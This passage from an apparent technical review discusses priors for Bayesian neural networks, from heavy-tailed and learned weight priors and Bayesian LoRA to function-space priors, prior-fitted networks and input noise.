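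A modeller rarely knows the smoothness or the structure in advance. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, show what this ignorance costs. They write a function of one variable as a sum of basis functions with random coefficients. The prior density of each coefficient falls as $\exp(-|x|^p/p)$, so $p = 2$ is a Gaussian, $p = 1$ a Laplace distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. If the prior assumes smoothness $a$ but the truth has a lower smoothness $\beta$, the error falls as

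$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + 1 + p(a-\beta))}.$$

For $a = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, halving the error takes 32 times as much data with a Gaussian prior and 16 times as much with a Laplace prior. As $p$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 8, the best possible. A Gaussian prior can also reach the best rate, but only if its assumed smoothness is right.

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, proved that deep ReLU networks can adapt in this way. Each weight is a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a Cauchy, multiplied by

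$$\sigma = e^{-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}}$$

for a small positive $\delta$. With 1,000 observations and $\delta$ close to zero, $\sigma$ is about $10^{-21}$, so practically every weight is zero under the prior. But a weight above 1 in size still has a probability of about $10^{-21}$, which costs 48 units of log probability. A thousand observations can easily outweigh that if the weight improves the fit. Under a Gaussian with the same scale the cost would be around $10^{41}$ units, and no realistic dataset could pay it. The tiny scale prevents overfitting, and the tails let the few useful weights escape.

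The resulting posterior contracts at the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when the function's smoothness and compositional structure are unknown and the network is much larger than necessary. The same holds for a mean-field approximation if its factors have finite variance and the same heavy-tailed shape as the prior.

Agapiou and colleagues tested the idea on a function with $\beta = 1$, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a prior scale that did not depend on the unknown smoothness. The table gives the average distance between the posterior mean and the true function over 100 simulated datasets.

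| Tail of the weight prior | 400 observations | 4,000 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 2 (Gaussian) | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| p = 1 (Laplace) | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| p = 1/4 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

The best constant function would have an error of about 0.93, so the Gaussian network barely fit the data. The comparison used untuned priors, and a Gaussian with a scale learned by marginal likelihood would presumably have done much better. According to Agapiou and colleagues, however, even a well-scaled Gaussian process can fail to adapt to a compositional structure, or to a function that is smooth in some places and rough in others.

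The main theorems also leave gaps that matter for uncertainty. They concern posteriors that give the data slightly less weight than Bayes' rule does, which is the opposite of cooling. Castillo and Egels say this choice is mainly technical. A contraction rate doesn't guarantee that intervals contain the truth as often as they should, because a posterior can concentrate around the right function quickly and still be too narrow at every sample size.

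### Priors from other tasks

Related datasets can inform the prior on weights that the new training set leaves unconstrained. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) start from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. They continue training it, record the weights along the way, and fit a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian's covariance reflects which combinations of weights could change without harming performance on ImageNet. This Gaussian becomes the prior for the new task, except in the new output layer, which gets an isotropic prior.

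First, though, they multiply the covariance by a factor chosen on held-out data from the new task. In the one-slope model, 10,000 earlier observations would leave the slope with a variance of about 0.0001. If the slope in the new task differs by 0.5, a hundred new observations would move the estimate only 1% of the way to the new slope. Multiplying the variance by 2,500 raises this to 96%. On CIFAR-10, too small a factor did much more harm than too large a one.

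The prior with the learned covariance performed better than an isotropic prior with the same centre, and accuracy improved as the covariance included more correlations between weights, up to a point. Averaging over posterior samples helped more with the learned prior than with an isotropic one. The gains on image segmentation were modest. With a ResNet-101, the standard overlap score rose from 75.5 to 76.3 on one dataset and from 77.0 to 77.6 on another.

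The effect on uncertainty was larger. Bayesian networks with the learned prior had the best likelihood and calibration of the methods compared. Bayesian networks with an isotropic prior were less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned networks but had a better test likelihood, so the fine-tuned networks were badly overconfident.

In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn the prior from many small datasets with the same source. Each unit's incoming weights have a Gaussian prior with a learned mean and covariance. For each dataset, auxiliary networks estimate suitable values for the hidden units, which turns every layer into a Bayesian linear regression with an exact solution. Training adjusts the prior and the auxiliary networks together to give good predictions on held-out points and an accurate approximate posterior.

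Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the sawtooth waves, step functions and artificial heartbeat signals in the training collections. Gaussian weight priors can therefore express very specific beliefs about functions if their means and covariances are right.

Rochussen and Fortuin then ran six inference methods under a standard prior and under a learned one, on three synthetic problems and on rainfall around Switzerland, with no observations from Switzerland. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but large differences between the methods remained. These results support part of Cheng and colleagues' advice, since good inference still matters, but they also show that a prior can matter a great deal when it contains real information.

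A learned prior can also overfit. In one experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin used data on male and female abalone, a kind of sea snail, to predict the ages of infant abalone. A prior learned from these two datasets overfitted, and the best model learned 80% of the prior and kept the rest standard. In a second experiment, with ten datasets of cells, the best model learned 50%. The method does not help a modeller who has only one dataset.

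### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Large language models suit pretrained priors because people mostly adapt them instead of training them from scratch. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a change $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, this reduces the number of learned parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536. A Bayesian version puts zero-mean Gaussian priors on $U$ and $V$, which centres the prior on the pretrained model.

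*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes several current methods. Laplace LoRA fits a Gaussian around a finished adapter, BLoB learns a variational posterior during fine-tuning, and Training-Free Bayesianization adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for an acceptable level. The comparison in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses $r = 8$, $\alpha = 16$ and ten samples per prediction. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on models of up to 30 billion parameters. It cut calibration error by up to 84% and negative log-likelihood by up to 76%, with similar accuracy, and used about 1.2 times the compute of ordinary LoRA training.

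Most of this work concerns the posterior, but the prior scale still needs a value. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, calculate it before fine-tuning begins. If the entries of $U$ and $V$ have variance $\sigma^2$, every entry of $\Delta W$ has variance $\theta = \alpha^2\sigma^4/r$, and to a good approximation the prior affects the outputs only through $\theta$. Let $e_n$ be the pretrained model's error on example $n$ and $g_n$ the gradient of its output with respect to the adapted weights. One change in the weights affects all the examples at once, so errors on examples with similar gradients should be correlated:

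$$\mathbb{E}[e_n e_m] \approx \theta\, g_n^\top g_m, \qquad n \neq m.$$

Label noise is independent between examples, so it drops out. A least-squares fit over all pairs of examples gives $\theta$. If errors on similar examples are unrelated, the estimate of $\theta$ is near zero and the prior keeps the model close to its pretrained state. The same $\theta$ works for any rank, but $\sigma^2$ changes with the rank. For example, going from rank 8 to rank 32 doubles $\sigma^2$. On the language model RoBERTa-large, this prior gave better likelihood and calibration than ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty or a prior chosen by marginal likelihood, and it needed no validation data.

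### Using the data twice

Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Tuning the prior on the training outputs and then conditioning on those outputs uses them twice. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues object that the usual methods choose the LoRA prior from the outcome of fine-tuning, although the prior should describe which changes are plausible before fine-tuning. They estimate the prior earlier, but they still use the training labels.

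The harm appears in the one-slope model if the observation is $y = 0.5$ instead of 2. The marginal likelihood is then highest at a prior variance of zero, which fixes the slope at zero and removes all epistemic uncertainty. This happens whenever $y$ is between −1 and 1, and would happen in 52% of datasets if slopes really varied with variance 1.

The problem is smaller when many weights share a variance. With 100 slopes and one observation of each, the estimate of $1 + s^2$ is typically off by only about 14%. Immer and colleagues learn at most around 400 prior settings for a ResNet, far fewer than its number of weights. They also describe the marginal likelihood as a form of cross-validation, since it scores the prediction of each label before the model is fitted to that label.

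A hierarchical prior removes the double use of the data, because the modeller fixes a distribution over variances in advance and averages over it. Suppose that variances of 0.01, 1 and 100 are equally likely a priori, and again $y = 0.5$. Picking the variance with the highest marginal likelihood gives 0.01, which makes the function's standard deviation 0.30 at $x = 3$. Averaging over all three variances makes it 1.61. Linhard and Filippone show that sampling some weights while optimizing the others also approximates a type-II method, so partly Bayesian networks run a similar risk with many more optimized quantities.

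Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reply that learning a prior is entirely principled if the labels differ from those in the likelihood, since past data shape every informative prior. But on most of their classification datasets, they tune the scaling factor on held-out images and then add those images to the training set for the final run, so the same labels inform both the prior and the likelihood. The effect is probably small because they tune only one number this way.

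Fortuin points out that the classical arguments for Bayesian decisions fail when the prior is misspecified. A person with a bad prior can accept bets that lose money on average, and Savage's theorem no longer guarantees optimal decisions. An isotropic Gaussian chosen for convenience has no better claim to these guarantees than a tuned prior, even though it uses the data only once. Marginal likelihoods can also become meaningless under a misspecified prior, so tuning the variance of a badly chosen family may not fix the prior.

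## Priors stated directly on the function

Tuning a weight prior can improve predictions, but the modeller can't compare the resulting variances with what they know about the problem. Another approach is to first describe plausible functions, usually with a Gaussian process, and then make the network match that description.

Someone predicting today's temperature from a position on a map might assume that temperatures usually lie within 20 degrees of the average, that nearby towns have similar temperatures, and that temperatures 1,000 kilometres apart are nearly unrelated. An RBF kernel with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a length scale of 300 kilometres expresses these assumptions. The prior correlation is 0.99 at 50 kilometres, 0.61 at 300 and 0.004 at 1,000, and two towns 50 kilometres apart typically differ by 1.7 degrees. A meteorologist could dispute any of these numbers. Matérn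 kernels give rougher functions, and other kernels give periodic ones.

The Gaussian process could make the predictions itself, but the computation time for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of observations, and the kernel cannot adapt to the outputs as a network's hidden features can. Putting a Gaussian process prior on a network is meant to combine assumptions that are easy to interpret with a model that scales and learns features.

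### Matching the weight prior to a Gaussian process

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep the weight prior but adjust it until functions from the network resemble functions from a chosen Gaussian process. They measure the resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It has a second form that needs only samples:

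$$W_1 = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}\big[\phi(\mathbf{f})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}\big[\phi(\mathbf{f})\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of a function's values at some measurement points, and $\phi$ is any scoring function whose output changes no faster than its input. A small second network serves as $\phi$. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose measurement points. The regression experiments used 100, of which 70% were training inputs and the rest random points from the input region.
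2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network under its current weight prior, and evaluate them all at those points.
3. Train the scoring network, for 200 steps by default, to make the gap between the two average scores as large as possible. The gap estimates the distance.
4. Draw new functions and move the parameters of the weight prior one step in the direction that shrinks the gap.

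The procedure never uses the training outputs, so it avoids the double use of data that is a problem with marginal likelihood. It also works with any target one can simulate. Tran and colleagues usually gave the kernel's length scale and amplitude their own distributions instead of fixing them. The simplest version adjusts one weight variance and one bias variance per layer. A hierarchical version learns a distribution over each variance. The most flexible version passes Gaussian weights through a chain of invertible transformations, but its size grows with the network, so they tried it only on small, fully connected networks.

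After matching, they sampled the posterior with stochastic-gradient HMC. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation.

| Method | LeNet-5 | ResNet-20 variant | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.1% | 87.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard Gaussian prior | 74.7% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Standard Gaussian prior, cold posterior | 74.1% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian prior matched to a Gaussian process | 75.2% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
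| Hierarchical prior, not matched | 75.2% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Hierarchical prior matched to a Gaussian process | 76.5% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

Matching helped in every case, and the matched hierarchical prior beat the cold posterior on all three networks. But the unmatched hierarchical prior, which contains no information about functions, improved on the standard Gaussian by more than matching did. Matching the hierarchical prior added about one percentage point. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting the layers' variances adjust.

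Matching takes much less computation than a search. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues cross-validated nine values for each of four variances, or 6,561 combinations. The search took more than a day on 16 server machines, nearly three months of processor time, and found settings only marginally better than those from matching. They say a four-core laptop can do the matching in reasonable time. Matched priors also helped in active learning. After ten rounds of choosing new examples by predictive variance, the matched Gaussian prior had a lower test error than the standard one on six of eight datasets and a slightly higher error on one.

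A network can match a target prior only with functions that it can compute. For example, we can fit the one-slope model $y = wx$ to a target Gaussian process with variance 1 everywhere and an RBF kernel of length scale 1. If we compare the two at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, the closest match by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.33. The function then has a standard deviation of 0.33 at $x = 1$ and 3.3 at $x = 10$, which was not a measurement point, while the target has a standard deviation of 1 at both.

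Making the network deeper is one way to widen the range of functions. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, instead keep a single wide hidden layer and learn its activation function together with the weight and bias variances. They represent the activation by a ratio of polynomials, a piecewise linear curve or a tiny network. Because a very wide layer is approximately a Gaussian process, they can use the closed form of the 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians,

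$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

and they need no scoring network. They estimate the means and covariances from 512 samples of each distribution.

Learning the activation alone was generally not enough to match a Matérn target with 1 or 16 inputs, but learning it together with the variances improved the fit significantly. The resulting network matched or beat the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues, and its simple Gaussian weight prior makes the posterior easier to sample. On a two-dimensional classification problem, it also came closer to the target posterior than a network with an activation that other researchers had derived analytically for the Matérn kernel. However, a layer wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process learns little about its features from the data.

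*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) infers the parameters of scientific simulators using Bayesian neural networks with a Gaussian process prior, and also tests a version at temperature 0.01.

### Variational inference over functions

A second family of methods drops the weight prior. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, still use a network with random weights as the approximate posterior $q$, but compare it with a prior $p$ over functions. They maximize

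$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big).$$

This is the usual variational objective with functions in place of weights. They proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence one can find by comparing the functions' values at a finite set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big) = \sup_{X}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X))\,\|\,p(f(X))\big).$$

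Nobody can search all finite sets, so Sun and colleagues first trained an adversary to look for the worst one. This generalized poorly because the worst set tends to lie near the training data, so nothing pushes the network to follow the prior elsewhere. They switched to random sets that combine training inputs with points from the region where they wanted predictions. The network's distribution over function values has no closed-form density, so they estimated the gradient of its log density from samples.

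One test used 20 noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap in the middle. With a periodic kernel in the prior, the network continued the wave beyond the data almost as the exact Gaussian process did, with slightly smaller error bars. A mean-field network with a Gaussian weight prior could not fit the points. The functional method had a lower error than mean-field inference on four of five small regression datasets. On yacht data the error fell from 1.17 to 0.61, while on wine data it rose from 0.643 to 0.673.

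The method also worked better with wide networks. Sun and colleagues tested it on problems in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward. They measured how much reward the program missed, on a scale where random choices score 100. Widening a one-layer mean-field network from 50 to 500 units worsened its score from 52.7 to 66.2, while the functional version stayed at about 41. But the Gaussian process that supplied the functional version's prior scored 41.7 on its own, so most of the benefit was available without a network.

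### The infinite divergence

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that if the prior is a non-degenerate Gaussian process, such as one with an RBF kernel, the divergence in the function-space variational objective is infinite for practically any network with a finite number of weights. The objective is then minus infinity for every setting of the network, so it can't be used to distinguish good approximations from bad ones.

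In the one-slope model, for example, suppose the slope is standard normal under $q$, and the prior makes the function's values at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ practically independent, each with variance 1. Under $q$, the second value is always exactly twice the first, but the prior gives this relation zero probability. The divergence is infinite because $q$ puts probability where the prior puts none. A network with a million weights has the same problem once the set has more than a million points.

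Burt and colleagues found a similar problem when both distributions come from ReLU networks with one hidden layer but different widths. If the two networks have the same architecture, the divergence over functions is no larger than the divergence over weights, so the functional objective is at least as tight a bound on the marginal likelihood.

Restricting the comparison to small sets of points makes the estimated divergence finite but too small, because the true divergence is the largest over all sets. The penalty for departing from the prior is then too weak. Burt and colleagues tested this on Bayesian linear regression, where they could calculate the right answer. With 20 features and 40 observations, every method based on finite sets overfitted to some degree. Choosing new random points at each step worked best, and estimating the gradients from samples made the overfitting worse. Sun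 and colleagues had noticed the risk and gave the penalty more weight, a heuristic correction.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to add a small variance $\gamma$ to every function value under both distributions. In the example with two inputs, the divergence is 3.0 for $\gamma = 0.01$ and 12.2 for $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches zero. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) uses this regularized divergence in its objective. It also replaces the network with its linear approximation around the mean weights, which makes $q$ a Gaussian process too. The divergence then has a formula at any set of $M$ points, and the error from using random points shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

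The result is no longer ordinary variational inference, because the objective does not bound the marginal likelihood of the original model. A larger $\gamma$ also weakens the prior, although Cinquin and Bamler found similar results across a wide range. On 11 regression datasets, their method ranked best on average for test likelihood among the six Bayesian network methods they compared. Small ReLU networks, however, underfitted when the prior favoured smooth functions, and their uncertainty collapsed when it favoured rough ones. Small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels.

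Other repairs change the prior or the divergence. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) takes the prior from the same network as the posterior, which keeps the divergence finite. Cinquin and Bamler object that the modeller must then specify a distribution over weights, which was the original difficulty. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) replaces the divergence with a Wasserstein distance. As *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) notes, the divergence between whole random functions is still rarely available, and current methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

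The Laplace approximation avoids the divergence altogether. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, train the network with a penalty on its outputs at a set $C$ of context points,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big)^\top K(C,C)^{-1}\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $K$ are the mean and kernel of the Gaussian process. Suppose the mean is zero and two context points have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.99. Outputs of 1 and 1 cost 0.5, while outputs of 1 and −1 cost 100. Unlike weight decay, this penalty acts directly on jagged functions. After training, they linearize the network and fit a Gaussian around the trained weights, with the same kernel setting the width.

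They tested the method on two problems where scientists know a good kernel. One is the monthly carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which combines a trend with a yearly cycle. The other is ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, where the kernel encodes the physics of fluid flow. The table gives the mean squared error and the test log-likelihood (higher is better).

| Method | Carbon dioxide: error | Carbon dioxide: log-likelihood | Currents: error | Currents: log-likelihood |
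| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, isotropic weight prior | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.032 | −126,845 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | −13,595 | 0.018 | −35.3 |
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.017 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian process | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.013 | −0.51 |

The function prior greatly helped the network on both problems. On carbon dioxide, the network's average predictions were much better than those of the Gaussian process with the same kernel, but its likelihood was much worse because all the networks underestimated the noise. On the currents, the pattern reversed. Cinquin and Bamler's method also did worse than the Gaussian process on the currents, with an error of 0.021 and a log-likelihood of −6.6. They concluded that the kernel already described the flow well enough that the network's tendencies did harm.

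This supports an objection by Rochussen and Fortuin, who write that Gaussian process priors turn Bayesian deep learning back into approximate Gaussian process inference. For a small dataset with a trustworthy kernel, the Gaussian process is the simpler choice. The network is easier to justify when exact inference is infeasible, or when the kernel is only roughly right and the network can learn what the kernel misses.

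### The prior holds only where someone checks it

All of these methods compare the network with the prior at a finite number of inputs, called context points. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues show that their penalty is never larger than the exact one, because it does not constrain the network between these points. Drawing new points at every training step helps, but the modeller must still decide where to draw them.

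The choice of context points can matter more than the method. In both papers, Cinquin and co-workers trained networks on images of digits or clothing, then used the predictive uncertainty to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They took their context points either from random noise or from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives the share of images that the best uncertainty threshold classified correctly.

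| Method | Context points | Trained on digits | Trained on clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| FSP-Laplace | Random noise | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| FSP-Laplace | Japanese characters | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Regularized divergence | Random noise | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Regularized divergence | Japanese characters | 98.0% | 99.7% |

When the context points were random noise, FSP-Laplace detected unfamiliar images no better than an ordinary network. When they were images of Japanese characters, detection was almost perfect. The kernel was supposed to make the network uncertain far from its training data, but the network learned this only when the context points resembled the unfamiliar images it would meet. A modeller who cannot guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like should expect results closer to those for random noise.

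Choosing the points at which to apply the prior is easier in low dimensions. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) models ship motion and places its points in the region that typical vessels visit. This is sensible for ordinary traffic, but the prior does not directly constrain predictions for a ship that does something unusual.

### Asking for uncertainty or limits at chosen inputs

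Some priors describe only part of the function. Noise contrastive priors, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018, encourage uncertainty at points made by adding random noise to the training inputs. Training adds a penalty when the network's distribution at those points departs from a wide one that the modeller chose. The noise is there only to locate the edge of the data, not to model errors in the recorded inputs.

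This requires no kernel, and it places the points near the data, which uniform sampling would rarely do in high dimensions. Sun and colleagues object that such a prior is too simple to help a network extrapolate a pattern. It can increase the network's uncertainty beyond the last training point, but it cannot encode the expectation that a yearly cycle will continue.

Other modellers know limits on the output. A price cannot be negative, and a dose–response curve may have to rise. Tran and colleagues mention work by Yang and colleagues that turns such constraints into a prior. In the one-slope model with prior variance 1 and the observation $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, the posterior gives the slope an 8% chance of being negative. Ruling out negative slopes raises the mean of the function at $x = 3$ from 3.00 to 3.34 and reduces its standard deviation from 2.12 to 1.84. A true constraint improves the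 error bar without more data. If the constraint is false, the prior gives the truth zero probability, and no amount of data can correct that.

Domain knowledge can also enter through the kernel, as in the model of ocean currents, or through the quantity the network represents. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) uses a network to estimate an unseen physical property at every point in space from indirect measurements. One of its methods puts the prior, for example a Gaussian process, directly on the network's outputs at chosen points. The network needed its inputs transformed into random waves to represent the Gaussian process properly, so here too the prior and the architecture had to fit each other.

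### Frozen prior functions

A different way to keep a network uncertain is to build the disagreement into its structure. An epistemic neural network takes a random number $z$ as an extra input, and each value of $z$ gives a different function. Its output is a sum,

$$f(x, z) = \text{trained part}(x, z) + \text{frozen part}(x, z),$$

sometimes with an ordinary prediction added. Suppose that for two values of $z$ the frozen part gives 1 and −1 at a training input whose label is 0.5. The trained part learns to add −0.5 and 1.5 there, and the two functions agree. Far from the data, nothing trains it to cancel the difference, and regularization keeps it small, so the functions go on disagreeing roughly as the frozen part does. The frozen part therefore acts as a prior over functions.

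The frozen part is usually a random network whose functions are not chosen deliberately. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, instead pretrain it to imitate draws from a reference process. They wanted to predict how strongly molecules bind to a target. Such measurements are bounded and skewed, so their reference process passes draws from a Gaussian process through an S-shaped function.

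On synthetic data with up to 64 inputs, the pretrained version was hardly better than the others when scored on one prediction at a time, but clearly better when scored on joint predictions for several inputs. Two models may each give two similar molecules a 50% chance of being potent, but under one the outcomes are independent, and under the other the molecules are either both potent or both not. Scoring one molecule at a time cannot distinguish these models. The chance that at least one of the pair is potent is 75% under the first and 50% under the second, which matters to a chemist choosing which molecules to make.

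They then simulated a drug search over 46,000 compounds, choosing 25 in each of 50 rounds. The table compares the potency of the ten best compounds they found with the result of choosing at random.

| Model guiding the search | Gain in potency over random choice |
| --- | --- |
| One network, always choosing its top predictions | 2.8-fold |
| Epistemic network, linear prior function | 5.9-fold |
| Epistemic network, random-wave prior function | 7.1-fold |
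| Epistemic network, pretrained prior function | 9.0-fold |

The test favours the pretrained prior because Wang-Henderson and colleagues generated 71% of the compounds and labelled them with a draw from a Gaussian process warped in much the same way as the reference process. Only the other 13,201 compounds were known inhibitors with real measurements. The group's second experiment used 50,000 real measurements from its company's library, but only with a linear prior function, so it does not test pretraining.

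### Prior-fitted networks

Prior-fitted networks go furthest, because they have no posterior over weights. Müller and colleagues introduced them in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). The modeller writes a program that generates whole datasets, each from a new random function. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, receives one generated dataset $D$ and a new input $x$, and learns to predict the hidden output $y$. Over many datasets, its average loss is

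$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The loss is smallest when the network's output equals the Bayesian predictive distribution under the prior that the program defines. Suppose the program draws both the slope and the observation noise from standard normal distributions and returns one observation at $x = 1$. A well-trained network that receives $y = 2$ will predict a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.35 at $x = 3$, in one pass and without computing a posterior for the slope. The network outputs only the total uncertainty, so separating the noise from the uncertainty about the slope takes extra work.

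TabPFN, by Hollmann and colleagues, applies the idea to tables. Its generator draws random causal graphs, passes noise through them and uses some of the resulting variables as columns and one as the label. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, they reported that on classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds an ensemble of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours. In November 2025, TabPFN-2.5 extended the range to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabPFN does no training on the new dataset, and its strong results show that a prior on datasets can contain useful information about real tables.

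The approach moves the choice of prior into the generator, and its predictions are Bayesian only for data of the kind the generator produces. In the one-slope model, exact inference would move the slope to 10 after observing $y = 20$ at $x = 1$. But $y = 20$ lies 14 standard deviations out under that prior, so training would never have included such a case, and the network's output there could be anything. The network must also process the whole dataset to make a prediction, which limits how large a dataset it can handle.

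### Kernels for images and text

Someone still has to choose the kernel or write the generator. Sun and colleagues fitted their kernels to the training data by marginal likelihood, which uses the data twice. Tran and colleagues did not, but acknowledge that choosing a Gaussian process as the target is "essentially heuristic". The choice can rest on existing knowledge when the data are temperatures or carbon dioxide levels, but it is much harder for images.

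Tran and colleagues' target for CIFAR-10 was an RBF kernel on the pixels, with a length scale of about 512 and a variance of about 8. With standardized pixels, the average squared distance between two images is 6,144, twice the number of pixel values. In their version of the kernel, the prior correlation between two such images is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{6{,}144}{512^2}\right) \approx 0.98.$$

Each class score then has a standard deviation of 2.8 across draws, but typically differs by only 0.6 between two images. A function drawn from this target therefore tends to favour the same few classes for every photograph, which is a milder form of the fault that Wenzel and colleagues found in the standard Gaussian prior. The target does not encode that two pictures of cats are alike, or that moving a cat three pixels to the left leaves its class unchanged. A convolutional network with random weights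 already reflects some of this. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore probably came from a better scale for the outputs, not from knowledge about images.

*Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) uses Bayesian convolutional networks as the prior over functions. This prior has the structure that a pixel kernel lacks, but the modeller must again choose a prior over weights. Text is harder still, because a sentence has no natural position in space. Under a kernel that counts shared words, "I would watch it again" and "I would not watch it again" would be nearly the same review.

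One solution is to apply the kernel to the internal features of a large pretrained model. Wang-Henderson and colleagues did this for molecules, using 768 features from a chemistry model. Two molecules then count as similar if the pretrained model represents them similarly, so the error bars depend on what that model learned.

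## Whether the reported uncertainty reflects noise in the inputs

All the priors so far, on weights or on functions, belong to models that treat the recorded input as exact. But a GPS position can be off by 50 metres, and a blood pressure reading differs from the patient's true pressure. The error bar of a standard Bayesian neural network leaves out these errors, however good its prior. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, attributes the omission to neural networks having developed in computer vision and language processing, where input noise is usually negligible.

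In the literature, the term "input uncertainty" refers to either output noise or input noise. Output noise is the randomness in $y$ that remains even when the input is exactly right, and the standard model covers it with its variance $\sigma^2$. Input noise is error in the recorded input.

### How input noise reaches the output

Let $\zeta$ be the true input and $x$ the recorded one:

$$x = \zeta + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = f(\zeta) + \varepsilon_y,$$

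where the errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$. If the input error is small, the function is nearly straight between $\zeta$ and $x$, so $f(\zeta) \approx f(x) - f'(x)\,\varepsilon_x$. The spread of the output for a given recorded input is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \sigma_y^2 + f'(x)^2\,\sigma_x^2.$$

Suppose the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the input noise 0.1. Where the function has slope 5, the variance is $0.09 + 25 \times 0.01 = 0.34$, so the standard deviation is 0.58, compared with 0.3 where the function is flat.

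A model with a single noise level must use the same variance in both regions. If half the data come from each, the best-fitting variance is the average, 0.215, which gives a standard deviation of 0.46. A nominal 95% interval then contains 88% of the outputs in the steep region and 99.8% in the flat one. Over all the data it contains 94%, so a check that pools the two regions would show almost no miscalibration.

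Weight uncertainty doesn't make up for the missing input noise, because it shrinks as the dataset grows, while the next recorded input is still off by about 0.1. The missing variance also grows with the number of inputs, because each one adds its squared slope times its error variance. With ten inputs, each with slope 5 and an independent error of 0.1, the standard deviation of the output is 1.61.

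The first-order formula fails when the function bends a lot within the range of the error. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give an exact version:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \zeta) \mid x\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \zeta] \mid x\big).$$

The first term is the output noise, averaged over the true inputs that could have produced $x$. The second measures how much the function varies across those inputs. The formula assumes that the recorded value adds no information about the output once the true value is known.

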